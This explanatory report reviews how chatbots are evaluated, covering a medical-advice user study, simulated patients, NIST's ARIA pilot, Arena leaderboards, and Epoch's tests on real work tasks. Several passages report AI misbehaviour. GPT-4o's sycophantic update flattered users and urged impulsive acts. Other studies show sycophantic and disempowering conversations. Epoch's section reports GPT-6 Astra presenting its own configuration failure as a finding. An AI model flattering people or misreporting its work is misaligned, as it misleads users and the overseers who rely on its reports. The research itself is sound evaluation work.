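### Chatbots and medical decisions

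*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they all agreed on the best of five actions, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

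The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario they chose an action and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

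On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

Choosing the right action matters more for a patient than naming the condition, and the gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller on this measure. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is nearly six percentage points, so the study could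 have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may also overstate the models' advantage, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to match. But the scoring rule cannot explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, because it applied to both.

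The study's internal validity is otherwise good. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance and did not tell participants which model they had. Similar numbers of people dropped out of each group after reaching the scenarios, 101 in total. Bean and colleagues cite similar results among professionals. In one earlier study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did either way.

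### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched each conversation for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model's reply and how much after it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | User named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

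One reason for the drop in the middle column is that users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

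The models made mistakes too. Two people given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. Even so, the first person's symptoms were alarming, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

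Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many users did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than choosing at random from the suggestions, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

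These two losses need different fixes. If the hospital's patients leave out symptoms, its chatbot should ask about fever, pain and the look of the wound before giving advice. If patients can't choose between several possible explanations, the chatbot should give them one clear instruction. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users listed the fewest on average. The differences between models are small and uncertain, but they suggest that fixing the first problem may not fix the second.

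### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Delays like this are common in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) analyses 11,628 reports and finds that randomised trials tested models with a median age of 21 months. It argues that researchers could shorten the delay by specifying the newest available model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can switch to a newer one.

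The result of repeating the experiment with current chatbots is hard to predict. Greater medical knowledge would do little to help users name conditions, since the 2024 models already named them almost every time when given the whole case. Greater knowledge could improve the advice on what to do, which was right only slightly more than half the time. A model that asked better questions might recover many of the symptoms that users leave out. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current chatbots, and their developers would have to repeat the experiment to get a better one.

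### Exam questions and simulated patients

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have predicted their results. They first tried MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, using the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Each scenario had between 6 and 40 questions, so some of the exam scores were very imprecise, which would weaken any correlation but can't explain gaps of 60 points.

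The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human results. Their choices were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

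A simulation that scored too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. For the choice of action, it did this only weakly, with human scores averaging two to three points higher when the simulated score was ten points higher. For naming conditions, the study found no relationship between the simulated and human scores, although ten scenarios per model were too few to rule out a modest one.

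In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the test of tool-using agents mentioned earlier. Here too, the simulators were too cooperative. They rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and they gave more positive feedback than people did. Developers can still use simulated users to find faults cheaply. If the hospital's chatbot fails with a clear and patient simulated user, it will probably fail with many real ones, but success with a simulated user is weak evidence that real patients will manage.

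### NIST's ARIA pilot

An experiment like Bean's measures how well people perform with a system. NIST has tried to combine such tests with expert judgements and users' opinions in its programme *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. A 2025 paper of the same name by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reports on the pilot, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Unlike Bean's experiment, the pilot had no control group, so it cannot show whether people did better with an application than without it.

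The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios, each standing in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode. This was a substitute for guarding dangerous information, such as details about biological materials. Meal Planner tested whether an application could serve people with different diets, which stood in for testing whether it works worse for some groups. Pathfinder covered travel planning, where the risk was that the application would state falsehoods confidently. These substitutes make testing safer, but an application that withholds spoilers may not withhold dangerous information equally well.

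NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing: NIST sends a short script of prompts.
- Red teaming: testers try to make the application break its rules.
- Field testing: testers use the application for something they might really want, such as a meal that suits their own diet.

Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, judging, for example, whether the application had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. The red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

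### From ratings to a risk score

NIST combines the labels and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe how it works. NIST first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and then combines the answers in four steps:

1. Summarise the answers to each question across all the dialogues.
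2. Average the question scores, separately for annotators and testers. For the field testers' questionnaires, use the median instead.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' scores to get one score for each level of testing.
4. Take the highest of the three as the overall score.

NIST (2025) published scores for one application in each scenario and warned that comparing scores across scenarios is not meaningful, because both the application and the task differ. The figures below can therefore be used only to compare levels of testing within one application.

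| Application and level | Annotators | Testers | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner, model testing | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Meal planner, red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Meal planner, field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| TV application, model testing | 2.29 | None | 2.29 |
| TV application, red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| TV application, field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |

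The published numbers fit the rules, apart from small rounding differences. In the meal planner's model testing, annotators' scores on five questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. In field testing, the mean of 3.56 and 2.03 is 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the level scores, 6.30. The TV application's overall score is 4.29, which comes from field testing.

Taking the maximum stops good results at one level from hiding bad ones at another. But it also makes the overall score depend entirely on one level, however little data that level has. Averaging the meal planner's three levels would give 4.16 instead of 6.30. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the planner's high model-testing scores come from small samples.

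The choice between mean and median also matters. The TV application's field testers produced question scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, which have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. Using the mean at this step would lower the field-testing score to 3.46. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then appear to reveal the most risk and would set the overall score.

### Why the levels disagreed

Greenberg and colleagues give three possible reasons why the meal planner looked so much worse in model testing than to its users. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may work poorly with single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble real use.

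Annotators answered five of the same questions at both levels, so the published scores allow a partial check. Their scores on those questions averaged 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for the field dialogues. The gap is just as large without the users' opinions, so users' failure to notice problems cannot be the main cause. The script is a more likely cause. All eight of its prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for them "the more raw, the better". Two began "Actually, this is what I meant", which would be hard to interpret for an application that received each prompt separately.

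The TV application's score rose from 2.29 to 4.29 mainly because NIST changed what it measured. On the five shared questions, the annotators' average rose only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of the increase came from questions that NIST asked only in field testing, especially those in the users' questionnaires.

Annotators and users also disagreed about the same field dialogues. Users gave the meal planner a lower risk score than annotators did, but gave the TV application a higher one. They disagreed partly because they answered different questions. Users rated qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, while annotators also looked for irrelevant material and outdated facts.

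Users and annotators both answered a question about broken rules. For the TV application, the users' score for spoilers was 0.00, while annotators gave rule-breaking a score of 3.26. Users may have failed to recognise spoilers for episodes they had not seen. But NIST also counts withholding permitted information as breaking a rule, so the application may instead have been too cautious, which would fit the users' middling scores for helpfulness and completeness. Someone would have to read the dialogues to find out which explanation is right.

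These scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Greenberg and colleagues report only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the pilot gave no estimates of uncertainty. Annotators made 65 labels about content quality. In red teaming, all three applications scored 4.69 for superfluous information. Applications doing three different tasks are unlikely to match so exactly, so this score probably reflects how NIST processed the few labels it had.

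The conversion to a risk scale also seems to add risk for some favourable answers. Users could strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree that the meal planner had given them information that conflicted with their diet. If the conversion is linear, as the published values suggest, a user who disagreed still added 3.33 points of risk. NIST also chose which questions counted towards validity and reliability after the testing was over. It says that future evaluations could choose them at the design stage, which would leave less room for the results to influence the choice.

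In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation and could help other organisations use the approach on their own applications. The hospital, for instance, could replace the meal scenario with questions about wound care. It would learn more from the separate scores and the dialogues behind them than from the overall score.

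### Role play, pay and low stakes

Participants in these studies know that nothing bad will happen if they choose wrongly. Bean's participants received £2.25 each, and some may have rushed. Low effort usually lowers scores in every group and shrinks the differences between groups, so it could have hidden a benefit of the chatbots. Low effort is a less convincing explanation for why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, unless chatting took more effort than a web search.

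Role play also changes what people know. Real patients can feel where the pain is and answer questions that the written scenario does not cover, but participants have a clear description of the symptoms, in words that a real patient might not think of. Fear could make real patients read a reply more carefully or stop them taking it in. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than Bean's participants, and the study cannot show which. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out urgency and stress, and recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with written scenarios.

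Paid volunteers may also differ from the people who will use the system. Bean's sample resembled the UK population in demographics, but everyone in it spoke English and could complete an online study. The hospital's patients include people who read English poorly or are taking strong painkillers, and they may find the chatbot harder to use. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

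NIST's field testers avoided some of the role play by planning meals and trips for themselves. But their requests had no answer key, so NIST needed annotators to judge the replies. The testers also didn't have to cook the meals or take the trips. NIST asked how likely they were to do so, but people often don't do what they say they will.

The hospital could make its own study more realistic by recruiting recently discharged patients, who know what recovery feels like, and paying a bonus for good decisions. It could also let them use the chatbot at home in the evening, when no nurse is there to help. Their health would still not depend on the answer, unlike in a trial with patients recovering from surgery.

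## Preference tests and user ratings

Many chatbot requests, unlike Bean's medical scenarios, have no agreed right answer. Patients may find one accurate explanation of how to dress a wound much clearer than another. In a preference test, evaluators show people two or more outputs or systems and ask which they prefer. AI companies use the results to choose which version to release and to train the next one, so mistakes in measuring preferences can change the products.

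### Votes, live experiments and thumbs

The best-known preference test is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote.

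In a live A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small, usually random, share of its users and compares them with the rest, who keep the old one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists the measures it uses, including thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. People in an A/B test are doing their own tasks, so the test is more realistic than a website for comparing models.

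Thumbs ratings are the simplest method. A user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply without comparing it with another. The rating shows only what the user thought of the reply, not what they did with it, which can be seen from edits and overrides in a log.

### Turning votes into scores

A leaderboard cannot simply count each model's wins, because a model that faces weak opponents will win more often. Most leaderboards of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the strength of opponents into account. It gives each model a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

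P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If people compare two chatbots, A and B, 100 times and prefer A in 64 cases, rearranging the formula gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. If B's score is 1,000, A's is about 1,100. The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary because only the gap affects the prediction. With so few votes, the gap is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 30 to 175 points.

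When there are more models, software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. It can then compare models that were never paired in a vote. If B beats a third chatbot, C, in 64% of votes, C's score is 900 and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that voters judge all three on a single scale of quality. It could be wrong if, for example, voters chose A over B because A gave more detail but liked C because it was brief.

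Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard mean very little. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's overall ranking in early September 2026 with 1,507 points (±5), while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 (±4). A two-point gap means the leader would win 50.3% of the time against Opus 4.6, counting ties as half a win. Every model in the top ten scored above 1,492, so the leader would beat the tenth in only about 52% of votes. A hospital choosing between these models would do better to compare their prices or test them on its own patients' questions.

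### Who votes

Arena's voters are people curious enough about AI to compare models without pay, and their tastes may differ from those of a hospital's patients. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how much such differences matter. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, balancing the sample across 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

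People's preferences differed most by age. The researchers ranked the models for each group and measured how far each model moved from its overall position. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

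The figure of 2.8 may overstate the disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so a few votes could move one of them several places. But chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally, because each group supplied a similar number of votes. So the finding that age matters more than politics or ethnicity is more reliable than the estimated size of the shift.

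The remedy is to recruit enough people from every group, then weight their votes to match the population that matters. Suppose 70% of a hospital's younger patients prefer chatbot A, but only 40% of its older patients do. If three-quarters of the voters are younger, A wins with 62.5% of the vote. But if three-quarters of the hospital's surgical patients are older, weighting the votes to match them cuts A's share to 47.5%, and A loses.

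Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to US and UK census figures. Weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers measured, and they did not balance the sample by education or income. Weighting also assumes that the older people who take part are like other older people. A 75-year-old who regularly completes online studies may be much more comfortable with a chatbot than most patients that age.

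All three authors work for Prolific, the company Bean used to recruit participants. Prolific sells access to the kind of sample their study favours. The authors have published their data, so people without that interest can check the analysis.

HUMAINE also shows that some qualities are hard to judge in an ordinary chat. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner. To handle ties, the researchers used an extended version of the Bradley-Terry model. If η is A's advantage over B with a particular voter, and ν measures how readily people declare a tie on a particular quality, then:

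- P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)
- P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)
- P(B wins) = e^(−η) / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

For two equally good models, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A tie rate of 10% then corresponds to a ν of about 0.2, and a rate of 65% to about 3.7. The models may have been equally safe, but people have little chance to judge safety from a conversation about sport or cooking. Petrova and colleagues recommend using special scenarios to test such qualities. The hospital could show patients how two chatbots reply to someone who wants to double a dose of painkillers.

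### Rising standards

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had stayed the same, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to update. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each year, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

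The researchers explain this with a threshold model. A voter sees two answers with perceived qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter says both are bad if max(q_a, q_b) < r, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 5. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, even though they still rate the first higher.

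Rising standards should therefore affect relative judgements less than absolute ones, and the votes from 2024 fit this prediction. "Both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.91 points a month between January and August, while the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell during the first months of the study, although those months had few votes.

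Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations. The trend fell only to 1.63 points when they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of each prompt, which suggests that harder questions were not the main cause. Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the trend. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

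The data identify voters by internet address, which several people may share. The data contain no text, so questions could have become harder in ways that the difficulty labels missed. The votes also cannot show whether people had come to want better answers or had become better at spotting flaws, either of which would make an unchanged product look worse.

This matters to companies that track thumbs ratings, because a thumbs-down is also an absolute verdict. A falling score may lead them to fix a model that has not changed. They may also overlook progress when the score stays flat. On Arena as a whole, the average model in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model in May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" verdicts was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

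One remedy is to freeze some reference models and have people judge them alongside current ones. Any change in how people judge the frozen models must come from the voters, their questions or the website. Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

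The hospital could keep two early versions of its chatbot for this purpose. If the rejection rate rises over a year from 15% to 23% for the old versions and from 15% to 25% for the live one, higher standards probably account for about eight of the live version's ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the raw figure as well as the adjusted one, since people who have come to expect more are still dissatisfied.

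### Private testing and unequal access

Companies want to rank well on Arena, which gives them a reason to tune models to its voters' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about two million votes and 243 models, and concluded that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Arena let companies enter unreleased versions of a model under other names and published a score only for the version the company released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before it launched Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. If all 27 deserve a score of 1,200 and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the highest measured score will be about 1,220 on average.

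Arena replied that this effect is small and temporary. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. It said the paper's much larger gains, of over 100 points, came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It also said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

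Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of finding which of 27 versions voters actually like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. It is a benefit only if the version Arena's voters like most is also the best for everyone else.

For the Llama 4 launch, Meta entered a version of its Maverick model in Arena's ranking that was customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes for people to inspect, added the publicly available version to the site and updated its policies. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, Willison criticised Arena's first reply for skipping the central issue. He saw that issue as companies being able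 to hide every score except their best, which gives them a strong incentive to game the ranking and keeps the public from learning how the other versions did.

Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received far more of the data. Based on the votes each model took part in, they estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that an early draft had credited open models with only 8.8%, when Arena's own figure was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the published paper counts open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received another 8.9%, for a combined 38.6%. Neither side's figures suggest that the data were spread evenly among companies, and Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

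Access to these data could help a company raise its score. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI rather than by human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data helps a model with similar questions, but not how many points it would add on the live site.

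The researchers asked Arena to publish all private scores, limit each company to about three private versions at a time and retire open and closed models at equal rates. Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. It agreed to mark retired models clearly and, when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to call the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It did not offer to publish scores for unreleased models.

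Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Arena now sells evaluation services to AI developers, including companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Even an accurate measure of what people like can lead a company to release a worse product. OpenAI learned this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

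OpenAI had a sensible reason to add user ratings as a reward signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But people also rate replies highly for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

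The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

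The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both measured users' approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win that approval, then used it to judge whether the model had improved. If people reward flattery, both steps favour a model that flatters. The testers' unease was valuable because it was a separate source of evidence. OpenAI has not published the A/B results or separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

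After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

### Choosing the assistant that agrees

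OpenAI had not offered its users a clear alternative to the flattering model. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 US adults that choice, asking them to discuss a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. Participants used the versions in random order and did not know which was which.

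When participants were asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them apparently wanted something other than advice, which a single preference question would not have revealed.

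In another of their studies, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three versions over three weeks or used no AI. Afterward, those who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They found no significant change in how much time people spent with others.

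The researchers also chose topics that invited poor decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so an assistant's agreement may do less harm in everyday use. The two studies had different participants, so they do not show whether the people most drawn to a sycophantic assistant are the ones it harms.

### How users rate harmful conversations

Anthropic has looked for the same conflict in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which talking to an AI gives someone false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or a course of action that conflicts with their values. For example, a user might ask an AI whether their partner is manipulative, get a confident yes, and send a break-up message the AI wrote.

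The researchers used a Claude model to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what the user did next, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause disempowerment. Anthropic reports severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. These rates are low, but a popular chatbot has enough conversations that they could still affect many people.

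To learn how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted the AI's value judgements. But users who seemed to have accepted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the mistakes.

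The low ratings after people acted are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. Users who rate conversations may also be unusual, and they tend to rate the ones that went especially well or badly. The researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a more balanced reply, and someone in distress might have been grateful for any help.

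Companies could reduce the problem by asking for a second rating. The hospital might ask patients to rate a reply immediately and again two weeks later, when they know whether the advice worked. A patient whom the chatbot had wrongly reassured about an infection would probably rate the reply very differently the second time. Late ratings would still miss errors that nobody discovered, so the hospital would also need to check medical records.

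### What preference tests do well

A preference test can reveal before release whether people will reject good advice. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 people on a campus in Bangalore transcripts from two chatbots. One followed medical guidelines. The other recommended unnecessary treatments common in India, such as antibiotics for a cold. Of the participants, 54% preferred the chatbot that over-prescribed in at least two of three cases. The share was 72% among people who had not gone beyond school and 36% among those with degrees. One participant saw no point in taking time off work just to be told to rest.

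The researchers then worked with doctors to add a short explanation to the correct advice, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. In a new group of 100 people, 85% preferred the correct chatbot. A benchmark that checked only the recommended treatment would have given the chatbot the same score with or without the explanation. The preference test showed the designers that they could keep the advice and improve how the chatbot presented it. However, the participants were judging advice about someone else's illness, and might not have followed it if they had been ill themselves.

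Users are the best judges of some qualities, such as whether a reply is too long, sounds cold or fits the task they had in mind. Experts may not notice that patients don't know a term. On sites such as Arena, people bring new questions every day, so developers cannot prepare for all of them as they can for a fixed test.

Disagreement between preferences and benchmarks is harder to interpret. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. Petrova and colleagues see this as a sign of how much benchmarks fail to measure. Some of the gap may instead come from flaws in voters' judgement, since the same paper cites earlier research in which human raters paid too little attention to factual errors and favoured assertive answers.

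In October 2026 Arena went beyond preferences by adding an alignment ranking, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking covers whether models take unrequested actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that a task is finished. A user could easily like a reply with any of these faults.

The hospital could combine the two kinds of judgement by having its surgeons first remove every reply that is wrong or unsafe, such as one recommending antibiotics the patient does not need. Patients could then vote for the explanation they find clearest among the rest.

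## Pilots inside one organisation or service

A pilot is a limited deployment in one organisation or service that helps managers decide whether and how to go further. Even if the hospital's surgeons have approved every reply and patients like the wording, nobody yet knows how the chatbot will work with the hospital's own records, night shifts and nurses. A careful pilot has four stages: tests on the organisation's past cases, silent mode, limited live use with a fallback, and a decision against criteria fixed beforehand. Patients are not at risk until the third stage, so the hospital should find as many faults as it can in the first two.

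### Tests on the organisation's own work

The hospital would begin by testing the chatbot on questions that patients have already asked. Staff could remove the names from 300 past messages, let the chatbot answer them and have nurses mark the replies. This can reveal faults that no general benchmark covers, such as searching the wrong operation's leaflet or misreading the ward's abbreviations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. Each task has a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A model's score is the share of those points it meets, and 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered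 six models and 11 tasks.

The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing mark, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of that work. The third or so that the models missed also tended to be the hard part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

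In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, so an employer using the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either. On Epoch's own tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

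The gap is less precise than it looks, because in a set of 11 tasks, like the one Epoch used in October, a model that failed two tasks outright would lose 18 points. Epoch also drops tasks once models can do them. It removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average therefore describes performance on the work that remains difficult, not the share of Epoch's jobs that AI can do. A hospital could use the same method but would have to write its own tasks.

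Past cases also reflect the judgements of the people who handled them. The hospital probably has detailed notes on patients who came back with infections and almost nothing on those who recovered at home. A test set built from the detailed notes would contain far too many infections, and a chatbot tuned on it would send too many people to the emergency department.

### Outside testers in Singapore

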